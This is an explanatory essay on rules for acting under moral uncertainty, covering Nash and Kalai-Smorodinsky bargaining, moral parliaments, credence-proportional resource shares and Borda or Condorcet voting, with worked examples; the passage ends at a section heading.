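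The planner can achieve a higher product with a lottery. If it logs everything with probability q and otherwise creates a reserve, the expected utility is q for timber and 1 − q for wildlife. The product is largest when q = 0.6, where it is 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.51. The planner therefore chooses this lottery, although the outcome will have zero utility for one of the goals. Preferring a lottery to each of its prizes violates the Independence axiom, which a weighted sum always satisfies.

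Mixed use loses because its utilities add up to 0.9, while those of any lottery between the other two options add up to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example in which the middle option scores 0.7 for both components. The Nash rule then selects the middle option over every other option and lottery for any weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

Dividing a goal in two does not affect the result, whereas it can under My Favourite Theory. If the planner splits the timber goal into hardwood and softwood goals, the product contains x^0.3 × x^0.3 instead of x^0.6, which is the same number.

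In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged Nash bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. By the time their paper appeared in a journal in 2024, they considered it an open question which was better.

### Two options

The 60:40 gamble is an instance of a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. If two components disagree about two options, lotteries between the options are available, and the disagreement point gives each component its worst available utility, then the Nash solution is always the random dictator, which picks each component's preferred option with probability equal to that component's weight.

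To see why, suppose each component's utility is 1 for its favourite option and 0 for the other. If the first component has weight p and gets its favourite with probability q, the agent maximises p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). A small increase in q raises the first term at a rate of p/q and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens at q = p.

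When there are only two options, the choice depends only on the weights. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable to abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. This person should eat meat with a probability of 90%, and the answer would be the same if the wrong were much graver. When a decision is considered alone, its importance under a theory can't be compared with that of other decisions, so it doesn't affect the result. It can when several decisions are bundled together.

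### Choosing the disagreement point

For the timber and wildlife bureaus, (0, 0) could be a prediction. Perhaps nobody would manage the forest if the talks failed, and it would burn down. Moral theories hold no real talks that could fail, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as a part of the rule that its designer has to choose, with the aim of getting reasonable verdicts. They list several candidates:

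- Each component gets its worst available utility. The designer can look for the worst over all options or only over the Pareto frontier, so that a terrible option nobody would choose does not count.
- The components get their expected utilities under the random dictator.
- The disagreement point is an outcome picked on other grounds, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best by non-moral standards.

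The disagreement point affects the result in two ways. It excludes any option that is worse for some component than disagreement, and it favors a component that has little to gain from an agreement. In the forest example with lotteries, timber and wildlife utilities add up to 1 everywhere on the Pareto frontier, so the amount left to divide is 1 − d₁ − d₂. Each component gets its disagreement utility plus a share of this amount equal to its weight, if some lottery gives that result.

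| If the components don't agree | Disagreement point (timber, wildlife) | Chance of logging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst available utility | (0, 0) | 60% |
| A random dictator decides | (0.6, 0.4) | 60% |
| Mixed use continues | (0.45, 0.45) | 51% |
| The forest stays as a reserve | (0, 1) | 0% |

In the last row, doing nothing already gives wildlife its best outcome. Every other option is worse for wildlife, so none is eligible, and the larger weight on timber has no effect.

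A component can also lose because disagreement would be terrible for it. Suppose that failed talks would close the sawmill, leaving timber with a utility of −2 and wildlife with 0. There are now 3 units to divide. Giving timber a 60% share would raise it to −0.2 and leave wildlife with 1.2, which no option provides. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that in such cases the solution is the nearest available point, which here is the full reserve. If the disagreement point is even more lopsided, a component with a weight of only 1% can win outright.

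Such effects make sense between bureaus, since an organisation that would lose a lot from a breakdown usually has to make concessions. They are harder to defend in one person's moral reasoning. The person would need a reason to think that the breakdown utilities show something about how much each theory should count, and there is no obvious reason to think so for any of the candidates.

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a disagreement point by imagining a market in which each moral theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. Without an agreement, each theory spends its share as it likes. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original product, without weights as exponents, because the credences already determine the shares.

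In one example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which favours funding contraception. Malaria nets are a good second choice under both theories. Each theory gets 10 if all the money goes to its preferred cause and −10 if it all goes to the opposing cause. Without an agreement, half the money goes to each cause, the effects cancel, and both theories get 0. If all the money goes to nets, each theory gets 3. The product of their gains is then 9, the largest available, so Jane buys nets.

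When the resources can't be divided, each theory instead gets to make the decision with a probability equal to its credence. This is the random dictator again, and bargaining can sometimes improve on it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts all the animals equally, while Shelly Kagan's view counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credence in both, a coin toss between saving all the giraffes and saving all the canaries is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts unblocked saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's. This option is better on both views, and it is the Nash solution.

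Sometimes there is nothing to trade, as when a person has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they should not. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable, and they offer an alternative in which the person takes the option the lottery is most likely to select. In the forest example, the planner would then log everything, as if it had followed its favourite goal.

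A component that rates every outcome equally causes trouble under any of these disagreement points. Greaves points out that the rule gives almost no guidance once the agent has some credence in such a theory. The theory can never gain anything over the disagreement point, so one factor is always zero and the whole product is zero for every eligible option. The agent could leave such theories out, but it would need to add that step to the rule.

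### When total and equal utility agree

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) defends the Nash solution without starting from Nash's conditions. It considers a utilitarian, who maximises the weighted average of people's utilities, and an egalitarian, who maximises the utility of whoever has the least. Both need a way to compare people's utility scales, and a bad choice of scale can make either view absurd. If one person's utilities are enormous, the utilitarian devotes nearly everything to that person. If one person's utility barely rises above zero whatever happens, that person is always the worst off, so the egalitarian maximises that person's utility alone.

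Suppose we know the weights and each person's zero point, lotteries are available, and some option gives everyone a positive utility. Garrabrant shows that we can then scale each person's utility so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian can agree on an option, and that this option is the Nash solution.

We can find these scales by taking the Nash solution, which maximises the weighted average of the logarithms, and rescaling each person's utility so that everyone gets exactly 1 from it. If another option had a weighted average utility above 1, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average utility. Close to 1, a logarithm changes at the same rate as the number, so the shift would also raise the average logarithm. But the Nash solution already has the highest average logarithm, so no such option exists. The Nash solution is therefore best for the utilitarian. It is also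 best for the egalitarian, because an option that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1.

In Bill and Jack's bargain, dividing Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5 makes each person's gain equal to 1. On these scales, the ball is worth about 0.17 to Bill and 0.2 to Jack, who gets it. Every other item also goes to the person who values it more.

In the forest example, rescaling divides timber utility by 0.6 and wildlife utility by 0.4. Logging everything then has a weighted total of 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1, and the full reserve has 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1. Any lottery between the two also totals 1, while mixed use totals only 0.9, so logging everything, the full reserve and their lotteries tie for first under the utilitarian rule. The egalitarian rule breaks the tie in favour of the 60:40 gamble, the only one of these options that gives both goals the same rescaled utility.

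Lloyd Shapley published a version of this result in 1969. Garrabrant at first overstated how often the agreed option is unique, and corrected this after the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld questioned it. If one of three people is always the worst off, an egalitarian who looks only at the lowest utility will accept almost any division between the other two. The Nash solution is the only possibility if everyone must also end up with equal utility.

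The argument shows that Nash bargaining can satisfy both the utilitarian and egalitarian ideals, which often conflict. It provides weaker support for the scales themselves, because we have to solve the bargaining problem to find them. Changing the available options generally changes the scales, so they can't show how much timber is really worth compared with wildlife. The compromise also favors the utilitarian ideal, and *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves a formal version of this claim.

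### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Economists have questioned Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives in particular. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that bargainers may reasonably aim higher when the best outcome they could hope for improves, even if they don't get it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this point has about as much merit for moral theories as for people.

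Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that another set of four conditions leads to a different solution. This set keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*). Monotonicity roughly requires that nobody end up worse off when new options become available and each bargainer's best possible outcome stays the same.

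The agent first finds the largest gain each component could get while the others receive at least their disagreement utilities. It then gives every component the same fraction of its largest gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. In the forest example, the largest gain is 1 for both components. The highest fraction they can both get is 0.5, from an even coin toss between logging everything and the full reserve. Without lotteries, mixed use is the only option that gives both components the same positive fraction, 0.45.

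The toss is even because the basic version ignores the weights. If the planner instead requires the two fractions to be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the result is the same 60:40 gamble as under the weighted Nash product.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ even with equal weights. Suppose mixed use scored 0.75 on both scales and was the choice under both rules. A new technique allows heavy logging with a timber utility of 1 and a wildlife utility of 0.7. Under the Nash rule, the planner switches to the new technique, since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. Wildlife utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7, although the planner has only gained an option and the best possible outcome for wildlife has not changed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with about a 77% chance of using the new technique and a 23% chance of a full reserve, which raises both expected utilities to about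 0.77.

Someone who thinks each component should benefit from new opportunities will prefer this result. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has to depend on each component's best outcome, even when the agent doesn't choose that outcome.

### Side payments

Bargaining becomes simpler if the components can pay each other. Nash considered the case where two people bargain and each values an extra pound the same however much they have gained or lost. They should then choose the bargain with the largest total gain, measured in money, and use a payment to split that gain equally.

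Suppose the timber bureau would pay up to £10 million to log everything rather than get nothing, and the wildlife bureau would pay up to £6 million for a full reserve. Mixed use is worth 45% of each amount, or £7.2 million in total. The bureaus therefore log everything, which creates the most value, and the timber bureau pays the wildlife bureau £4 million. The timber bureau gains £6 million and the wildlife bureau gains £4 million, in proportion to their weights. They no longer need a lottery or mixed use.

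The essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* uses a more extreme example. Alice and Bob must divide a pile of tokens that would earn Alice at most $1 and Bob at most $1 billion. Without side payments, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each of them half the tokens, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. With side payments, both solutions have Bob take all the tokens and give Alice $500 million, because the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line on which each dollar Bob gives up goes to Alice. A reader objected that an even split ignores Bob's far greater ability to use the tokens. The author replied that Alice's agreement is just as necessary as Bob's. This dispute is again about the disagreement point, since both would get nothing without a deal.

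*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* also analyses payments that lose some of their value when transferred. If the loss is zero, the bargainers have money in Nash's sense, and if it is infinitely large, the problem is the same as bargaining without payments.

Nash's 1950 model also assumes that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. But the wildlife bureau might be able to delay the timber bureau's permits. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) studies two-person games in which players can act against each other as well as make payments, and finds that the earlier solutions by Nash, Raiffa and Selten all give the same result. Kalai and Kalai's method divides a game into a cooperative part, where the players share the best joint total equally, and a competitive part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If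 the bureaus could create £10 million together, and the timber bureau would finish £2 million ahead in an outright contest, the timber bureau would receive £6 million and the wildlife bureau £4 million.

Moral theories have no money to exchange, so the side-payments essay suggests that an agent's components could trade their weights instead. It refers to work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on a system that serves several people with different beliefs. In effect, those people bet their influence over the system's later decisions on what it will observe next, and whoever predicts better gets more weight.

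## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

In a moral parliament, the agent imagines an assembly where each component utility function has delegates in proportion to its weight. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide. This procedure is less precisely defined than Nash bargaining, which picks an agreement with a formula.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord, and described it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009). In the post's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues in return for getting their way on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential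 risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left a lot undetermined.

As late as 2019, richard_ngo could not find a paper that worked out the idea of a moral parliament in detail (*Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*). Newberry and Ord's 2021 report then set out a specific version.

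### The procedure

Newberry and Ord's parliament works in five steps:

1. Each component gets delegates in proportion to its weight. In the simplest case, one percentage point of credence buys one delegate.
2. The agent puts a motion to the parliament, with a list of options.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
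4. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will settle the matter and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting.
5. The agent ignores the lottery and takes the option with the most votes, as in an ordinary plurality election.

The delegates must not know about the last step. If 60 timber delegates knew that the most popular option always wins, they could outvote 40 wildlife delegates every time and would have no reason to concede anything. If they believe that a lottery will decide, they think the wildlife delegates have a 40% chance of getting their way, so an option that both sides like becomes attractive. The pretence is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. The agent doesn't hold a real lottery because it could select an option that almost every delegate opposes.

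Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the agent can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same device in the version of their market model that avoids randomness. They argue that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan, which a lottery doesn't provide.

If every delegate voted for their own favourite, proportional chances voting would be the same as the random dictator. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because the delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise.

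### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the model on Kira, who is choosing between three dishes and divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that differ in whether they count the welfare of only humans, all vertebrates, or all animals, including clams. The fourth forbids eating pork.

| Option | Humans only (40%) | Vertebrates (30%) | All animals (10%) | No pork (20%) |
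|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, because the humans-only view has the most credence. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. The example doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate the weighted sum, but this method would plausibly select the curry, since the other dishes may be seriously wrong and at worst Kira would enjoy the curry a little less.

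Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry too. The all-animals delegates want to steer votes away from the linguine, everyone except the humans-only delegates wants to steer votes away from the pork pie, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

It is hard to see how the delegates would reach this deal if dinner were the only motion. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the humans-only delegates rank it last and prefer any lottery with some chance of another dish. The vertebrate delegates would lose little by switching from linguine to curry. But the switch would not make the pork pie less likely to win the supposed lottery, and the delegates who want it have nothing to offer in return.

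Suppose the delegates make no deal. The vertebrate delegates vote for linguine, and the no-pork delegates, who accept either linguine or curry, vote for curry. The pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes, although 60 of the 100 delegates consider it wrong. If the no-pork delegates vote for linguine instead, linguine wins with 50. Curry is likely to win only if the delegates can also trade votes on other motions, which Newberry and Ord allow. The humans-only delegates have little at stake over dinner and might trade their votes on it for support on something they care about more.

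*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 online discussion, covers the general problem. Delegates who agree that one option is terrible have no reason to unite behind a single alternative, because scattering their votes keeps that option's chance in a lottery just as low. Under plurality, scattered votes can let it win. Contributors suggested approval voting, where delegates can vote for several options, or a series of elimination rounds in which delegates forget the earlier rounds. They also suggested voting on only two options at a time, though pairwise votes can form a cycle in which every option loses to another.

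### The forest vote

In the original forest example, the timber delegates expect a utility of 0.6 from the pretended lottery and the wildlife delegates expect 0.4, as under the random dictator. Mixed use would give each side 0.45, which is better for wildlife but worse for timber, so the timber delegates refuse it.

Smaller deals fail as well. If one timber delegate and one wildlife delegate both switch to mixed use, each side loses a vote worth 1 to it and gains two worth 0.45 each, or 0.9 in total. The delegates therefore make no deal, timber wins by 60 votes to 40, and the planner logs everything. Believing in the lottery protects a minority only when it leads to a deal, so the wildlife delegates' goal gets nothing, even though they negotiated as if they had a 40% chance of a reserve.

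The last step can also give the majority less than it expected. Suppose mixed use scored 0.55 on both scales. A pair of delegates, one from each side, would then gain by switching their votes to mixed use, since two votes worth 0.55 are better than one worth 1. If 40 delegates from each side switched, the timber delegates would expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, because 20 of them would still vote for logging everything. But mixed use wins with 80 votes, so the timber delegates get 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 they expected without a deal.

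With only two options, the delegates have nothing to trade, so the more probable of two theories wins, as under My Favourite Theory, however bad its choice is according to the other. A contributor to the 2014 discussion proposed adding dummy motions that the agent will never carry out. The delegates would not know which motions were dummies, so those who care most about the real decision could trade their votes on the dummies for votes on it. This might produce a better choice, but the result would depend on which dummies the agent invented.

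### What the model leaves open

Bostrom did not say who sets the agenda. Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense and say the parliament should meet for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. They acknowledge that the scale of a motion matters, because a broader motion leaves more room for trades.

The rules of negotiation are also unsettled. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but had no full definition of it. Even at Kira's dinner, a threat can be hard to tell from a trade. Suppose the no-pork delegates ask the all-animals delegates for a favour in return for voting for the curry. This is an ordinary trade if the no-pork delegates would otherwise have voted for linguine, but a threat if they would have voted for the curry anyway. They consider both dishes permissible, so the model doesn't determine how they would have voted.

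Even honest negotiation may not have a single result. A case adapted from *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* shows why. The planner must assign each half of the forest, north and south, to either timber or wildlife. Timber gains 2 from the north and 1 from the south, while wildlife gains 1 from the north and 2 from the south. Timber has a weight of 0.76 and wildlife 0.24. Without a deal, timber has a 76% chance of winning each half, so its expected gain is 2.28 and wildlife's is 0.72.

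Both sides benefit if wildlife gives up northern votes for southern ones, but the model doesn't specify the exchange rate, and reasonable accounts of the negotiation lead to different decisions. One contributor expected delegates to trade votes one for one. Wildlife would then exchange its 24% of the northern votes for 24% of the southern votes, which leaves timber with 52% in the south, so timber wins both halves. Others proposed maximizing Nash's original product, with the lottery as the disagreement point. The product is largest when timber is certain of the north and has 46% of the votes in the south, so wildlife wins the south.

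Replacing the negotiation with a formula like Nash's gives a definite result, but the formula then determines the decision, and the parliament is mostly a way to picture the calculation.

### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord show that the other rules for moral uncertainty can be described as parliaments too:

| Rule | Equivalent parliament |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The party with the most delegates has absolute power |
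| My Favourite Option | Delegates approve every option they consider permissible, and the most approved option wins |
| Weighted sum | Delegates score every option, and the highest total wins |

The last two parliaments forbid deals and strategic voting. Each way of comparing theories corresponds to a different restriction on the scores delegates can give. Range normalisation, for example, requires every delegate to give the worst option 0 and the best option 1. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also uses the term "moral parliament" broadly. The guide to its Moral Parliament Tool includes voting and bargaining methods, but also lists My Favourite Theory under "non-democratic methods".

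If almost any rule counts as a parliament, we learn very little about what a rule will recommend from calling it a parliament. Newberry and Ord accept that this may look like a problem, but reply that a common framework makes the rules easier to compare and lets philosophers draw on political theory. They also concede that political theory has no agreed design for a parliament, and that fully specifying the model may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

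Some versions of the parliament differ from a weighted sum. In the example of the two forest halves, timber and wildlife have the same pattern of utilities, so any normalisation that depends only on the pattern scales them equally. The weighted sum then gives timber both halves, since 0.76 × 1 is more than 0.24 × 2, whereas the parliament that uses Nash's product gives wildlife the south. The negotiation is the distinctive part of the model, and also the part that Newberry and Ord specify least.

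They suggest that a parliament may still be easier to use than a weighted sum, because people can imagine a debate more easily than they can calculate expected choiceworthiness. But imagining a debate can mislead. In the case of Kira's dinner, it is easy to imagine the delegates agreeing on curry without asking what each side would gain from it.

### Giving each component a share of the resources

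Kaczmarek, Harry Lloyd and Michael Plant imagine a market with property owners instead of delegates. Lloyd and Plant had already proposed similar models separately.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Each theory gets a share of the money proportional to its credence. No trade would benefit both theories, so the donor gives 60% to health and 40% to the future. If each theory values a dollar to its preferred cause five times as highly as a dollar to the other, maximizing the credence-weighted sum of their values would instead give everything to health.

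Nash bargaining can also produce a split other than 60:40. In one of Lloyd's examples, the health theory is risk-averse and the random dictator is the disagreement point. The health theory then accepts about half the money to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is risk-averse.

The theories can trade time as well as money. If one theory most values climate research and the other most values donations to health, the first can give the second money in exchange for working hours, and the person then does more research and donates more to health. When a decision can't be divided, Lloyd uses the random dictator, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, and lets the theories make contracts before the draw.

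Some moral theories lack the utility functions that the Nash product requires, so Lloyd uses rankings to settle these contracts instead. The agent first discards any deal that is worse than no deal under some theory, and any deal that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. Under each theory, a remaining deal's score is the fraction of remaining deals that it matches or beats. The agent picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the remaining deals rank, from best to worst, X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z under three theories. Deal Y scores 2/3, 2/3 and 1, while X and Z each score only 1/3 under at least one theory, so the agent picks Y.

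A theory can get much less from a contract about the future than it was promised. In another of Lloyd's cases, one theory spends its 50 units of a resource on the other's favourite cause. In return, it is promised control of about 25 extra units of a later payment that has a 20% chance of arriving. If the payment arrives, the agent recalculates the contract as if it had always known the payment would come, and the theory gets only about 5 extra units. Lloyd defends the recalculation by arguing that the agent should not be bound by outdated evidence. That may be right for one person's moral theories, but a real bureau would hesitate to sign such a contract.

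*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives a less formal account in which each subagent receives a share of the person's money and time. If the subagents' priorities are unrelated, each spends its own share. If their favourite projects would cancel out, they may agree to support a third, as Jane's theories did with malaria nets. Whether they agree depends on the size of their shares, since a subagent with £1,000 may prefer to let an opponent with £1 undo a little of its work rather than compromise.

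Plant also considers a diner with 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible. The larger subagent prefers meat but doesn't care much, so it agrees to a salad in return for a later concession, perhaps more charity work. It could instead overpower the smaller one, which would give the same result as My Favourite Theory. Plant expects this to be rare, because the smaller subagent could refuse to cooperate when the larger one later wants its resources. This deterrent works only if the smaller subagent has something to withhold in a later decision.

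An objection to all three models is that they assume proportional shares instead of deriving them. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory builds in a proportional split as the default. The fact that the models produce a 60:40 split of a donation is therefore not independent evidence for them. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of Nash bargaining, by contrast, credence sets each theory's bargaining power, and the bargain determines how the money is divided.

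The case for proportional shares therefore rests mainly on the intuition that they are fair. Lloyd considers whether this intuition could be a bias, like investors' tendency to divide their savings evenly among the funds they are offered. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while those offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put one-fifth in bonds. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection better than any similar intuition about investments. Greaves disagrees, and holds that splitting a donation is just as appealing when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts.

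## How can goals that only rank their options be combined?

Some goals supply only a ranking, without the strengths of preference that a sum or a Nash product needs. This can happen when a goal's ranking of lotteries violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics, which treats lying as worse than failing to help someone in need but not as bad as murder, violates at least Continuity. Placing lying on a scale between the other two would require a gamble between them that is exactly as bad as a lie, and Kant's ethics seems to allow no such gamble. Theories designed to match common-sense judgements may violate Independence, because many people's intuitions do so in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries.

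Some theories provide even less than a ranking. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, describes an extreme libertarian view in which morality consists entirely of prohibitions, so it only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible.

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) calls a theory merely ordinal if any set of numbers in the right order represents it equally well. Suppose the wildlife goal in the original forest example only ranks the full reserve first, mixed use second and logging everything last. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 then represent this ranking as well as the original 1, 0.45 and 0. The weighted sum selects logging with the original numbers, but with the new ones mixed use scores 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.63, compared with 0.6 for logging. Range normalisation can't determine which set to use, because both already run from 0 to 1.

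The Nash product has the same problem. If lotteries are available and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the original numbers lead to a 60:40 gamble between logging and a reserve, while the new numbers lead to a gamble of about 73:27 between mixed use and logging. Neither rule gives a definite answer until someone supplies strengths of preference, which a goal that only ranks its options lacks.

### Three ways to count rankings

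Voting theory deals with rankings like these, since a ballot can rank candidates without showing how strongly the voter feels. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the 18th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

MacAskill and colleagues compare voting rules in the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. She has credence in three theories that only rank these options:

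| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Duty-based | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Option selects the conviction, because it has the highest chance of being best, 35%.

Pairwise majority compares options two at a time. One option beats another if the theories that rank it higher have more combined credence. The retrial beats a conviction by 65% to 35% and an acquittal by 69% to 31%, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other.

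The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, multiplies the points by the theory's credence, and adds up the results:

- Convict: 0.35 × 2 = 0.70
- Retrial: 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34
- Acquit: 0.34 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 0.96

The retrial wins again. (To handle ties, MacAskill and colleagues also subtract a point for each option ranked higher. This doesn't change the order when there are no ties.)

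In the forest example, logging everything scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, mixed use scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the full reserve scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the planner logs everything. Mixed use would score 1.0 with any weights, because both goals rank exactly one option below it, and the favourite of the goal with the larger weight always scores more. Mixed use would therefore lose under the Borda rule even if it were 99% as good for each goal as that goal's favourite.

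### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority does not always produce a winner. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager called Jason has three job applicants, here called Anna, Ben and Carl. Anna is a single mother with no other prospects of work, Ben is the best qualified, and Carl comes from a poor background but has other options. Jason has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them Anna, Ben, Carl, 30% in one that ranks them Ben, Carl, Anna, and 40% in one that ranks them Carl, Anna, Ben.

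Anna beats Ben by 70% to 30%, Ben beats Carl by 60% to 40%, and Carl beats Anna by 70% to 30%. This is a Condorcet cycle, the same pattern that narrow normalisation can produce. MacAskill and colleagues think Carl should get the job because the three rankings are rotations of one another, so the one with the most credence should prevail. The Borda rule also picks Carl, with scores of 1.1 for Carl, 1.0 for Anna and 0.9 for Ben. The Simpson–Kramer method, which breaks cycles by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest, picks Carl too. His only defeat is by 20 percentage points, while Anna and Ben each lose once by 40.

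Cycles are one symptom of a more general difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy four conditions. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, explains them as follows:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Pareto: if every component ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
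- Non-dictatorship: no single component always determines the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each component orders X and Y. (Nash's condition has the same name but concerns the removal of options from a bargain.)

My Favourite Theory makes the component with the largest weight a dictator. Pairwise majority violates unrestricted domain because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule both violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

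Maskin shows how this happens under the Borda rule. Suppose components with 45% of the weight rank three options X, Z, Y, and the other 55% rank them Y, X, Z. X wins with a score of 1.45, against 1.10 for Y. If the first group's ranking changes to X, Y, Z, the score for Y rises to 1.55 and Y wins, even though every component still orders X and Y as before.

### The case for the Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues reject My Favourite Option because it ignores everything below first place. Julia is certain that a retrial is at least the second-best option, and it is only one percentage point less likely than a conviction to be the best. They think her certainty should outweigh that difference.

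Methods that always select a Condorcet winner, when there is one, avoid this mistake, and voting theorists often regard them as the gold standard. MacAskill and colleagues initially find the choice between these methods and the Borda rule unclear. They imagine a tennis tournament where one player narrowly wins every match, and another narrowly loses to the first but easily beats everyone else. A Condorcet method ranks the undefeated player first, while the Borda rule ranks the other player first because it counts margins, and both rankings have some appeal.

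Their main objection to Condorcet methods concerns changes in credence. They propose a condition called Updating Consistency: if an agent becomes more confident in a theory, and its other credences shrink in proportion, the result should not become worse according to that theory. Their example is Jane, a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), travel moderately armed (C) or travel heavily armed (D). She then hears new arguments for the last of her five theories:

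| Ranking, best to worst | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the update, the Simpson–Kramer method selects D, whose worst defeat is by 4/16, while every other option's worst defeat is by at least 6/16. After the update, D loses to C by 8/20 and B's worst defeat is by 2/20, so the method selects B. But the theory that Jane now finds more plausible ranks B below D. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under any Condorcet method, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to the selection of an option that the theory ranks lower.

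Under the Borda rule, extra credence in a theory can't move the choice to an option that theory ranks lower, as long as every theory only ranks the options. If X already has a higher total than Y, extra credence in a theory that ranks X above Y only adds to X's lead. In Jane's case, the extra credence moves the Borda choice from A, which the last theory ranks worst, to D, which it ranks second.

Other rules that give points for each position also satisfy Updating Consistency, even if the points are unevenly spaced. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, based on a 1974 result by Peyton Young. Cancellation requires all the options to tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one.

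Someone might object that an agent with 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A should choose B as a safe middle option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would be a kind of risk aversion, and that agents who are risk-neutral when theories specify how much better one option is than another should be risk-neutral here too. This reply is not fully convincing, because risk neutrality normally means giving equal weight to equal differences in value, and a theory that only ranks options does not establish which differences are equal.

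### Does a ranking contain hidden strengths?

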